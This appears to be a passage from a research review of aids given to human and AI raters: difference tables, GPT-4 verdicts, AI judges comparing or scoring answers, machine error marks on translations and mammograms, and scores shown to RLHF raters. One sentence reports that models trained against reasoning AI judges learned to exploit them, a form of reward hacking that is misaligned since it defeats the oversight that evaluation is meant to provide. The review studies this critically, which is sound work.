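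Annotators tended to revise their choices toward the correct text when the table had won the eight-draft tournament, but a table from a single unchecked draft could lead them away from it. Yan and colleagues plot the scores in a chart but give no effect sizes in the text and describe no significance test, so the direction of the result is clearer than its size. Most annotators said the tables helped them understand the texts, and one wrote that a table had clarified "the implications of the two answers". Others complained that tables contained false statements, and they did so more often when the table came from a single draft.

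The contrast between the two kinds of table is the most informative part of the study. Both came with the same invitation to reconsider, so the invitation alone can't explain why one kind helped raters and the other misled them. Unless the difference was chance, the contents of the tables must have mattered. This also means that some raters followed bad tables. A better filter raises q, defined earlier as the share of cases in which the aid points to the right choice, but it doesn't make raters better at resisting the aid when it points to the wrong one.

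The gain over the first verdicts is harder to interpret, because no group looked again without a table. People change their minds even without new information, as the three-day retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Random changes wouldn't raise accuracy, but a second, more careful reading might, so some of the gain may come from the extra time rather than the table. On the other hand, annotators had to give reasons only if they changed their verdict, which probably discouraged some changes.

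The table could also raise the average score merely by making raters more willing to pick a side, without giving them any useful information. Suppose raters who call a tie lean toward the correct text 60% of the time. A tie scores 0, but picking the text they lean toward would score 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Separate counts of moves from wrong to right, from right to wrong and out of ties would show how much of the gain arose this way.

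"Correct" here also means agreeing with the people who labelled the same pairs for earlier datasets. A table can raise that agreement by pointing out a real flaw, or by drawing attention to whatever the earlier labellers happened to reward. If they liked thorough answers, for instance, a table with more entries in one column could push raters toward the longer text and raise their measured accuracy. A stronger version of the study would include one group that takes a second look without a table and another that sees tables with planted errors. It would also use pairs for which somebody has independently established the right answer.

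### GPT-4's verdict, shown to people who disagreed

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a better-known study, also showed raters an aid after they had voted. In it, 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared chatbots' answers to 80 questions called MT-Bench. If a rater's vote differed from GPT-4's, the rater saw GPT-4's written judgment and could call it wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote.

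Raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. So in about 41%, they found the judgment reasonable but kept their vote. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better, but they didn't check the changed votes against an independent answer, so the numbers don't establish this.

The aid could also move votes only toward GPT-4, whether or not GPT-4 was right, because raters who already agreed with it saw no argument for the other side. Setting ties aside, GPT-4 and the raters agreed on 85% of votes. If a third of the remaining 15% switched, agreement would rise to about 90%. A developer who validated GPT-4 as a judge by its agreement with people would then be partly measuring how persuasive it is.

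Reasonableness is an easy standard for a judgment to meet, as one of the paper's own examples shows. GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan twice, with their order swapped. Both times it rated the first answer higher, as more detailed and wider in range. A rater who saw either judgment alone could easily have found it reasonable.

Arguments about facts are easier to check. In another example, GPT-4 endorsed a bookshop bill of $295 after writing out the sum as 100 + 90 + 90, which is 280. A rater who added the numbers would catch the mistake. GPT-4 could solve the problem on its own but got it wrong when shown an incorrect answer. Over 20 trials on maths questions, it accepted an incorrect answer 14 times with the standard instructions, 6 times when told to solve the problem first, and 3 times when it solved the problem before seeing either answer and then received its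 solution as a reference. This last method resembles a person deciding before seeing advice.

Yan and colleagues' tables list differences and leave the verdict to the rater, whereas GPT-4's judgments give reasons for preferring one output. The 34% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would change their vote after seeing a neutral table. Both studies record an unaided verdict first. An experiment that shows the aid from the start can't measure how the same person would have judged the same pair without it.

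### Giving AI judges the same help

Yan and colleagues also tested how AI judges respond to different parts of the table. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges on five sets of 249 to 291 pairs each, covering summaries, chatbot answers and news search results. Naming the aspects without saying how the texts compared on them raised accuracy in six of the ten combinations of judge and set and lowered it in four, with an average gain of about 0.2 points. The largest drop was 4.4 points, when GPT-3.5 had to choose the less harmful answer. The full table raised accuracy in all ten combinations, by about 6 points on average.

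The judges could have achieved much of that gain without a table. When they reasoned in ordinary prose eight times and took a majority vote, they came within about 2.6 points of the full table on average. The table still did better in every combination, which suggests that stating the differences explicitly helped. An instruction to consider accuracy helped these judges much less than being told what each text said.

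An explanation that the judge writes for itself may add even less. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model score the same answers under six sets of instructions. They then trained copies of a smaller model on the resulting preferences and compared the copies on standard benchmarks. When the judge saw two answers together, the trained model averaged 41.5 out of 100. Requiring an explanation raised this to 41.8, and giving the judge general guidelines lowered it to 41.3. Combining explanations, general guidelines and guidelines tailored to each task lowered it to 40.3. The best result, 43.5, came from scoring one answer at a time with no guidelines or explanations.

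These figures describe the trained model and don't directly measure the judge's accuracy. Gaps of a few tenths of a point could also come from chance variation in training. The two-point gap between judging answers together and judging them singly is larger, and researchers have studied it more closely in other experiments.

### Judging one output at a time

Comparing outputs side by side can make an AI judge easier to distract. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took the answer a judge had rejected and had it rewritten to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. Judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers, but the preference implied by their scores flipped in only 9% when they scored each answer separately. The four judges were open-weight models with 3 to 72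 billion parameters, and the larger ones were not reliably more resistant.

In another test, both answers followed their formatting instructions perfectly and differed only in style. Judges comparing them called a tie at most 7% of the time, even though they were told to consider only the formatting. Judges scoring them separately gave identical scores at least 85% of the time. This resembles the distinction bias found in people.

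However, separate scoring isn't always better. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both methods on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on deceptive pairs, where one answer follows the instructions and the other looks polished but doesn't follow them. The table shows how often each judge matched the human label.

| AI judge | Deceptive pairs, scored separately | Deceptive pairs, compared | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared |
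|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

On deceptive pairs, GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when it compared the answers, so the polish was misleading it. Comparing lowered accuracy by 16 points for GPT-3.5 and by 2 for GPT-4o. All of these models are now old, and the drop may be smaller still for current ones.

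Direct comparison may do better than separate scoring on ordinary pairs largely because it produces fewer ties. A judge that gives whole-number scores often gives two answers the same score, which counts as a miss if the human label names a winner. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time when comparing and 60% when scoring separately, but 85% of the time with either method once they set ties aside. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) shows a similar pattern when it compares GPT-4.1's direct verdicts with a different alternative, a method that checks which individual facts each answer contains. GPT-4.1 reversed more human votes than the fact-based method (1,102 against 817), but it also matched more of them (2,298 against 1,862). Where both the person and the method picked a winner, GPT-4.1 agreed with the person 68% of the time and the fact-based method 70%.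 Most of GPT-4.1's extra reversals therefore came from calling fewer ties.

Newer work hasn't settled whether AI judges do better when they score answers separately or compare them. The two small OpenAI judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?* regularly picked a winner between answers that they scored almost equally when rating each separately, with average gaps of 0.2 and 0.4 on a ten-point scale. On 28% of the questions, more than a fifth of repeated trials went against the majority verdict. In *To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026), by contrast, small judges were close to guessing when they assessed single pieces of reasoning and much steadier when they compared two. The right answers in that test came from a stronger AI model, so they may share some of its biases. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that models trained against either kind of judge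 learned to produce answers that exploited it, even though the judges reasoned before giving a verdict.

Judges can also identify the right difference and still choose wrongly. Jeong and colleagues had a judge list the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before choosing between them, then read 100 cases in which it chose wrongly. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. More highlighting would have helped little in those cases, because the judge had already found the flaw but given it too little weight. Writing out reasons made all four judges in the table less accurate on deceptive pairs, some slightly and others clearly.

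Having the judge write notes on each answer without seeing the other, and only then compare them, helped more. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score on deceptive pairs from 68% to 78%. Notes in the same format, written with both answers in view, left it at 69%, so the benefit came from the separation. GPT-4o, already at 86%, barely changed. Yan and colleagues' system writes its tables with both texts in view. A table assembled from separate notes might therefore exaggerate superficial differences less, but that would need testing with human raters too.

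## Machine-placed marks on translations and mammograms

Translation researchers have tested a simpler aid on people. A machine marks the passages that look wrong, and the rater then judges the whole translation. Radiologists have used similar marks on mammograms since the late 1990s, and they also make the overall judgment themselves. Unlike a highlighted difference, an error mark indicates that something is wrong at that spot, which can be incorrect.

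### Marks by GPT-4, scores by translators

In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) wanted to cut the cost of comparing translation systems for the yearly Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). In the method they started from, a rater marks each error in a translation as minor or major, then scores the translation from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect). Much of the rater's time goes into searching for errors, so they had GPT-4 search first. They had it mark too many errors rather than too few, because deleting a false mark takes less effort than finding a missed error. Raters could delete, move, regrade or add marks, and then chose the score themselves without seeing a suggested one.

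The raters were 21 professional translators, all native German speakers. They judged German translations of 207 English segments, which averaged 18 words each. The translations came from 12 machine systems and one human translator. The table compares their ratings with those of raters who judged the same material without machine marks.

| Measure | Without machine marks | With machine marks |
|---|---|---|
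| Marked errors per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Share of errors marked as major | 37% | 46% |
| Mean score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Time per marked error | 71 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Correlation between two raters' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between one rater's first and repeat scores | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The time per marked error fell by more than half, but this overstates the time saved. Raters spent nearly as long on each segment as before, and the finished segments had more marks mainly because GPT-4 had already supplied an average of 1.51 per segment. When GPT-4 had marked exactly one error, raters deleted the mark 28% of the time and changed nothing 62% of the time. They made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they don't seem to have gradually started approving everything.

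Zouhar and colleagues think the marks help mainly through accurate priming, meaning that raters have the likely errors in mind when they choose a score. They also suspect that priming lowered the scores, because the marks "highlight the negative aspects of the translation". Whether priming makes the scores more accurate depends on how many of the marks are right and how well raters reject the wrong ones.

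### Damage that the machine left unmarked

A rater who trusts the marks too much could overlook an error because the machine didn't mark it. To test for this, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations and left the damage unmarked. In one example, a sentence about someone postponing a meeting ended with "squirrels are never". Each rater judged both the damaged and the undamaged version, in random order. There were 12 such checks for every 100 ordinary segments.

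Raters who saw machine marks flagged the damage 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without marks, so by this measure they weren't treating unmarked text as correct. However, they gave the undamaged version the better score less often, 76% of the time compared with 86%.

The average scores help explain how both results can be true. Both groups gave the damaged versions 52.6 on average, but raters with marks gave the undamaged versions 75.8, while raters without them gave 79.5. The gap between versions was therefore about 23 points with marks and 27 without, and a smaller gap makes ties and reversals more likely. Perhaps raters who already saw several marks treated the nonsense as one more error. The AI judges studied by Jeong and colleagues similarly described a flaw correctly but then gave it too little weight. For a comparison query, a drop in correct rankings matters more than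 a rise in the number of errors flagged.

The test is also easy, because a mention of squirrels in a sentence about a meeting is easier to notice than a wrong date. An aid could help raters detect such nonsense and still lead them to overlook subtler errors.

Raters became warier of GPT-4's marks after a check that contained unmarked damage. They accepted 84% of the marks in the document just before a check and 73% in the document just after it. Zouhar and colleagues describe this as a slight loss of trust and a sign that raters notice the machine's mistakes. But nothing suggests that the later marks were worse, so raters may have under-relied on them by deleting some correct ones too.

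### Flaws noticed or flaws suggested

The five-point fall in the mean score could mean that unaided raters had overlooked real errors, or that aided raters accepted doubtful marks and lowered their scores to match. Other research shows that unaided raters overlook many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026), 13 carefully selected professional translators re-examined English-to-Russian translations from WMT's 2024 evaluation, without time pressure. They took a median of 6.3 minutes per segment and marked 4.66 errors on average, compared with 34 seconds and 0.65 errors for the original raters.

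The Russian segments were about twice as long as the German ones. Per 100 words, the raters who had GPT-4's marks flagged about nine errors, Popov's experts about thirteen, and the ordinary unaided raters in both studies only about two. The comparison is rough because the languages, systems and instructions also differed, but it suggests that many of the extra errors flagged with GPT-4's marks could well have been real.

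Closer reading can also lower scores without machine-placed marks. The eight sets of translations that Popov and colleagues studied averaged about 87 in WMT's data. A second group of raters, who used nearly the same procedure but spent two and a half minutes per segment, gave them an average of about 71. The experts, who marked the most errors, gave an average of about 78, although they scored accuracy and fluency separately. So more careful raters can be expected to give lower scores, but finding more errors doesn't lower scores by a fixed amount.

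The higher agreement between raters can't show which explanation is right, because people who start from the same marks tend to reach similar scores whether or not the marks are correct. Zouhar and colleagues accept this for scores calculated from the marks by a formula, where the correlation between raters rose from 0.33 to 0.67. They are less cautious about the scores that raters chose themselves, about 2,000 of which ranked the systems as reliably as 2,500 unaided scores. They argue that uncritical acceptance of the machine's output can't be the cause, since only people assigned the scores, but those people had already seen the marks. "Reliably" here means only that a small sample gives the same ranking as the full data from the same method. The mathematical argument linking this to quality assumes that the method doesn't favour any particular system.

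That assumption may be false. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first both by GPT-4's own marks and by the scores of raters who edited those marks. It may have been the best system, but Zouhar and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the method favours systems built on the model that supplies the marks. If a model overlooks its own typical mistakes, its translations will reach the raters with fewer marks, and adding more raters won't correct the imbalance. An equal five-point drop for every system would leave the ranking unchanged. Zouhar and colleagues suggest taking marks from two models to reduce the problem.

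Comparing the scores with outside evidence is more informative than measuring agreement. For individual segments, the aided scores matched a separate set of expert error annotations more closely than the unaided scores did. For ranking whole systems, aided and unaided scores matched the experts about equally well. The segment result suggests that at least some of the marks helped raters notice real flaws.

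Zouhar and colleagues also propose a further saving, skipping segments where GPT-4 finds no errors, but the experiment supports this less strongly. These segments made up about 24% of the total. Raters added no errors to 88% of them, and giving all of them a perfect score changed the order of only one pair of systems. But the raters had already seen that GPT-4 found no errors in these segments, so a fairer test would use raters who hadn't.

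### False marks among real ones

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite kind of error by adding false marks to one document for each of two language pairs. They put the marks on one or two words that none of three earlier raters had considered wrong, labelled each mark a major error, and mixed the false marks with a human rater's genuine ones. The professional translators who reviewed the documents didn't know where any of the marks came from.

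On average, these translators left the false marks unchanged 13% of the time in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% of the time in English-to-German ones. A few translators raised the averages. The median rates were 9% and 14%, but one translator kept 79% of the false marks. A team that looked only at the average could miss a rater who was accepting most false marks.

In the main part of the experiment, translators reviewed marks from one of two AI systems. They kept about half of the marks unchanged, deleted about a quarter and added roughly two for every one the machine had made. They ended up with 2.5 to 2.8 times as many marks as the machine. Unaided translators had marked about 2.7 times as many errors as the machine, so, unlike in the GPT-4 experiment, the aid didn't greatly change how many errors people marked. Any improvement must have come mainly from which errors they marked.

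To measure improvement, Riley and colleagues compared the results with reference sets that people had marked and then revised without machine marks. Translators who started from machine marks came closer to these references in both language pairs, apart from one tie. They also took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. This is much better evidence of improvement than agreement among raters who all saw the same marks, because arbitrary influence from the machine wouldn't bring raters closer to people who worked without it. The comparison could still miss an error that people and machines both tend to make. Riley and colleagues also warn that marks from a weaker system might not help.

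Machines find some kinds of error more easily than others, which affects where their marks direct attention. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) compared marks by four AI models with marks by people, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. On major errors, three of the models matched people almost as well as people matched each other (0.41 to 0.43 against 0.45). On minor errors, the models scored only 0.12 to 0.17, against 0.33 between people. Marks from such models could lead raters to focus on mistranslations and pay too little attention to awkward phrasing. That could distort comparisons between the best systems, which Popov and colleagues found may already be more accurate than human translators but still write less fluently.

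### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

As far as its published descriptions show, WMT has not adopted machine marks for its main evaluations. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters in the 2025 evaluation marked errors themselves before choosing a score. The organisers expected the errors that raters found to prime them and make the scores more robust. The organisers dropped quality checks because of their cost and low reliability. Instead, they had every rater for a given language complete the same control task, so that they could estimate each rater's strictness and reliability.

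WMT's plan for 2026 (WMT, 2026) had people mark errors in several translations side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Contrastive ESA*. Raters worked in a program called Pearmut, which has an option for pre-filled machine marks (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026, *Pearmut*), but WMT's plan doesn't include them. The evaluation produced 561,481 error marks on 102,060 items, or about 5.5 per item (*In the Blind*, 2026).

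WMT has a good reason to avoid machine marks, though this may not have been the organisers' motive. It uses the human marks as ground truth in a separate contest between automatic error detectors, and a detector that had drafted those marks would have an unfair advantage. Zouhar and colleagues advise against using their method when the results will also be used to evaluate such tools.

### Marks on mammograms

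Computer-aided detection in breast cancer screening is an older form of the same aid. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a trained reader, usually a radiologist, decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Later tests can establish who had cancer, so researchers can count the cancers found and the false alarms.

Studies need to count both correct and false recalls because marks can increase both. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists read mammograms from 120 women, with and without marks. Thirty-one of the women developed cancer after screening had cleared them. With marks, the radiologists' recall rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1% for the women who developed cancer and from 16.9% to 23.9% for the others.

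The marks may have done little more than make the radiologists more willing to recall any patient. In the usual model from signal detection theory, a reader recalls a case when their suspicion exceeds a threshold. If the marks only lowered that threshold, by enough to produce the additional false alarms, the model predicts that the share of cancers recalled would rise to about 41.5%, very close to what happened. The software had marked 82% of the cases without cancer, which could explain a general rise in suspicion. Lowering the threshold may still be worthwhile if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary test, but a clinic can do that without buying software.

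In everyday use, older software of this kind appears to have brought no clear benefit. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* summarises a study of 323,973 women between 2003 and 2009, in which readers found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it. False-alarm rates were almost identical.

An average effect close to zero can hide effects in both directions. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed an experiment that had found no significant effect of marks. In it, 50 readers examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with marks and once without. Povyakalo and colleagues measured each cancer's difficulty by how many readers missed it without marks, and each reader's skill as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy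 women recalled, also without marks.

For the 44 less skilled readers, marks increased detection of easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. For the six most skilled, marks reduced detection of difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). These six found about 40% of the difficult cancers without marks.

The harm to the best readers is less certain than it looks. Povyakalo and colleagues chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the pattern in the data, and the unaided figure for the top six is based on only 89 decisions. They also used the same unaided readings to identify the best readers and to measure how well those readers did without marks. Some of the six probably had a lucky session, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. Without marks, the six found a share of the difficult cancers about 11 percentage points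 higher than the other readers did. If that whole lead was luck, it could account for most of the 14.5-point fall. Povyakalo and colleagues doubt that this effect had much influence, because their measure of skill wasn't significantly correlated with the share of cancers found, but the correlation was close to significant (p = 0.08).

### How an unmarked area comes to look clear

The software in that experiment did worse on the cancers that readers also found difficult. It marked 37 of the 45 easier ones but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. If readers take a missing mark as reassurance, they will be falsely reassured mostly about the cancers they need help detecting. Povyakalo and colleagues found no significant effect when they analysed the unmarked cancers separately, so their data don't establish that false reassurance is what went wrong.

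Other studies give more direct evidence. Patient Care, a publication for doctors, describes one in which readers looked for visible masses. Readers found 83.1% of the cancers the software marked, compared with 82.7% without the software. They found only 30.1% of the cancers it failed to mark, compared with 37.4% without it. At those rates, the software would have to mark about 95% of cancers for readers to find as many with it as without it. Povyakalo and colleagues also describe two earlier studies that deliberately included many cancers the software had missed. Radiologists in these studies found significantly fewer cancers with the software than without it. One of the two is *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004).

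Readers don't have to be lazy for this to happen, because a missing mark is real evidence that an area is healthy. Suppose that a reader thinks a faint area has a 20% chance of being cancer. Going by the counts for easier and difficult cancers, the software in the 50-reader experiment missed 19 of 60, or about 32%. (Elsewhere Povyakalo and colleagues put the number missed at 15, which would make the result below 7% instead of 9%.) Suppose also that it would leave 80% of equally suspicious healthy areas unmarked. If no mark appears, the chance of cancer falls to

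(0.2 × 0.32) / (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 9%.

But the software missed 11 of the 15 difficult cancers, or 73%. If the area is as hard to judge as those were, the same calculation gives about 19%, hardly lower than the reader's first estimate. A reader who relies on the software's overall record will therefore be much too reassured by a missing mark in a difficult case. This could also explain why skilled readers would lose the most, since they are the ones likely to have suspected the area. A reader who noticed nothing would miss the cancer with or without the software.

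Marks can also affect where people look. Someone reading a mammogram who spends time checking several false marks may search the rest of the image less carefully, or stop searching once they have explained every mark. The same could happen to a translator working on a heavily marked paragraph, although the test with planted nonsense showed no sign of it.

One remedy is to keep the marks hidden until the reader asks about a particular area. Medical Xpress' *Interactive decision support system ups breast CA detection* (2013) reports that readers found more malignant masses this way than with ordinary marks. Readers have to notice an area before asking about it, so they can't be reassured by a lack of marks before they search. But the software can no longer point out something they have overlooked. In translation, raters could mark a text themselves and then ask the machine about passages they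 were unsure of. The two translation experiments showed the machine's marks from the start, so they didn't test whether raters do better by searching first.

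## Showing raters a score for each option

A score beside each option comes much closer to a verdict than a mark on a mammogram, which points at one spot and leaves the overall judgment to the reader. With scores, the rater only has to see which number is better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the formula that a learning algorithm uses to interpret them. They tried displaying a number, training people to use it, and rewording the question. They had taught everyone the rules of the game being judged, and so knew the true value of every option, which researchers almost never know when raters compare written answers.

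### Points collected and points given up

In the game, a van makes deliveries on a grid of streets. Each move subtracts one point, or two on brick. A coin adds a point and a roadblock takes one away. Reaching the destination adds 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the game. Raters compared two short paths, usually of three moves each.

One way to score a path is its partial return, the points collected along the way:

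G = r₁ + r₂ + r₃.

Another is its regret, which measures how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. Let V be the most points that a perfect driver could still collect from a given square. Then

regret = V(start) − [G + V(end)].

The part in brackets is the best final score still reachable after the path, so a path of only best moves has a regret of zero. Either statistic can go into the Bradley–Terry formula. If people choose by partial return, P(A over B) = σ(G_A − G_B). If they choose by regret, P(A over B) = σ(regret_B − regret_A), because less regret is better.

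The paper illustrates the difference with two paths, one that collects more points and one made up of the best moves. In a similar case, suppose the destination is five moves away, so the best final score is 50 − 5 = 45. One path turns away to fetch a coin and ends six moves from the destination. The other heads straight for the destination but ends two moves short.

| Path | Points collected | Best score still to come | Best final score | Regret |
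|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the coin | −2 | 44 | 42 | 3 |
| Heads for the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |

Someone who chooses by partial return picks the coin path about 73% of the time, while someone who chooses by regret picks the direct path about 95% of the time.

Regret seems closer than partial return to how people naturally judge. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) found that it predicted unaided choices better. In one of the paper's examples, one car is speeding toward a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because only the second has lost points so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

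Developers can have good reason to want raters to favour the car that is about to crash. Most algorithms of this kind use the partial return formula, which is simpler, and work out the future consequences themselves, so they only need raters to report that a scrape is worse than no scrape. If raters also take the future into account, the algorithm learns how good each move is in light of what follows, but treats that as the points the move earns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, found that this error does little harm if developers avoid one pitfall. Still, a choice can be a poor judgment of driving but useful training data, and usefulness as training data is a different standard from accuracy, agreement, speed or fit with reflection.

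### A number on the screen

In the display experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. The screen called regret "opportunity cost" and also showed the regret group the two scores whose difference is the regret. Everyone answered the same question, "Which shows better behavior?", for 35 to 50 pairs of paths. Nobody told them to use the numbers. All three groups had seen both statistics while practising the game, so the control group knew what they were but didn't see them when choosing.

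Raters' choices shifted significantly toward the path that did better on whichever statistic they were shown (p < 0.01 for both statistics). The table gives the share of choices that favored the path with the better value of each statistic, in this experiment and the later ones. "Influenced" means the group that the researchers were steering toward that statistic.

| Experiment | Partial return, control | Partial return, influenced | Regret, control | Regret, influenced |
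|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number displayed | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Question reworded | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The shifts of 27 and 20 points in the top row are large, given that people were free to ignore the score. The significance tests treat every choice as a separate observation even though each person made dozens, but differences this large would still be significant after a reasonable correction.

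Displaying regret gave people information they would have struggled to work out, because regret depends on the best route from every square. Displaying partial return mostly saved them some addition, and it also seems to have drawn their attention away from how much a path improved the van's prospects. In the paper's plots, the control group's choices depended on both that improvement and the points collected, while people who saw the points paid much less attention to the improvement. Although the number was accurate, seeing it made people less likely to choose the path a good driver would take.

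Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then fitted a reward function to each group's choices and found the best way to drive according to it. They scored that driving in the real game on a scale from 0 for random driving to 1 for perfect driving. They counted any score above 0.9 as near-optimal. When the algorithm used the matching formula, choices made with a number displayed led to near-optimal driving more often than unaided choices did. With partial return, this advantage disappeared at the largest training set size.

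Part of the improvement for partial return may come from more informative pairs of paths rather than from the display. If every path has three moves, adding the same amount to the value of every move changes both totals equally. The choices then can't show whether driving loses or earns points, and an algorithm that gets this wrong may keep the van driving forever. Pairs in which one path ends the game early help solve this problem, and the researchers collected such pairs in a second round. (In the first version of the paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included that round in their participant counts of 64, 65 and 50.) The fitting used 1,793 choices per group, more than any group made in the first round, so it must have included choices from both rounds. The second round supplied 46% of the choices from people who saw partial return but only 21% of the control group's. The regret formula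 doesn't have this problem with paths of equal length, so the result for regret is more convincing.

### Training people to use a rule

A developer who could display the true score of every option would not need raters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore treat the display as a proof of concept and offer training and rewording as the practical methods.

In the training experiment, ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten learned only the game. The trained groups practised on 18 pairs, with feedback on the last 12. The researchers also told them how not to choose, instructing the partial return group, for instance, to ignore whether the van looked likely to score more later. Each person then judged 50 new pairs with no number on the screen.

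Both trained groups followed their rule about 75% of the time. Compared with the control group, this was an increase of 22 percentage points for partial return but only 7 for regret, which the control group already followed 69% of the time. The partial return group was also asked a different final question: which path had "the highest score so far", rather than which path they preferred. Part of the effect may therefore come from asking people to do a sum instead of state a preference.

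Following the rule more closely didn't always help the algorithm. Choices from the regret group led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's, but choices from the partial return group did comparatively poorly, even when the algorithm used the partial return formula. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few pairs in which one path reached the destination early. Adding 50 such pairs artificially improved the results, which supports their explanation.

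A developer would also want the training to carry over to tasks whose true reward nobody knows. To test this, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another 20 people on the delivery game, then had them judge a spaceship game with different point values. A control group of ten learned both games without the training. The partial return rule carried over well, with 86% of choices following it, compared with 60% in the control group. The regret rule didn't carry over.

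The researchers blame fatigue for the regret group's choices fitting the formula no better than the control group's. On seven-point scales, people trained on regret found it harder to stay focused than people trained on partial return (2.4 against 1.2, where 7 is very difficult) and felt less able to work out their statistic (4.6 against 6.0, where 7 is very good). There was also less room for improvement, because 73% of the control group's choices already agreed with regret. The regret group's choices did lead to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's, but with ten people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. The same caution applies to the other small experiments.

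### Changing only the question

Participants in the wording experiment saw no numbers and received no training in either rule. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes moved choices about ten points toward partial return, which the researchers report as significant (p < 0.05). The question about decision-making made no significant difference.

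The ten-point shift is weaker evidence than it looks. If one person's choices correlate at 0.1, the figure used earlier for raters who share working conditions, the roughly 435 choices in each group carry about as much information as 76 independent ones, and a gap of ten points could easily arise by chance. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 people they recruited, either for misunderstanding the game or for preferring a path that hit a sheep. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Excluding people at such different rates after random assignment can make the groups no longer comparable.

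A follow-up with ten people per group showed that the effect of a question's wording is hard to predict. The researchers added tunnels that send the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. In a game with luck, the regret of each move is V(s) − Q(s, a), where Q(s, a) is the average score a perfect driver would get after making move a from square s. A lucky exit therefore doesn't lower a path's regret. The researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the outcome, including luck. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it significantly moved choices toward regret, which ignores luck.

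Research on framing suggests that describing the same option in new words can affect answers. These questions also differ in meaning, so someone who prefers the direct path can consistently say that the coin path has better immediate outcomes. In their position paper on RLHF, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when raters disagree only because they read a criterion differently, developers should fix the question before treating the answers as a difference in values. A narrower question can openly clarify the criterion, since raters can see what they are judging. The developer then has to treat the answers as judgments about immediate outcomes, not about the path as a whole.

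### Expressing a preference or changing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe each person as having a reward function, meaning a sense of how much each event is worth, and a rule for turning it into choices. They say the display, the training and the wording are meant to change the rule without changing the reward function, and so without changing what the person wants.

There is good evidence that the aids changed how people used the point values, and didn't just teach them the values better. The researchers could examine this because they had taught everyone the same values and tested them afterwards. They argue that if one group had understood the values better, both statistics should have predicted its choices better. Instead, in the display and training experiments with the delivery game, each statistic best predicted the choices of the group that the researchers had steered toward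 it.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people's wants stay the same. Participants received a flat fee and had no reason to care about coins or sheep beyond the instructions, so the experiment can't show whether a displayed number would change what people want when they do have a personal stake. The researchers also didn't bring participants back later to see whether they still followed the number or rule without being asked to.

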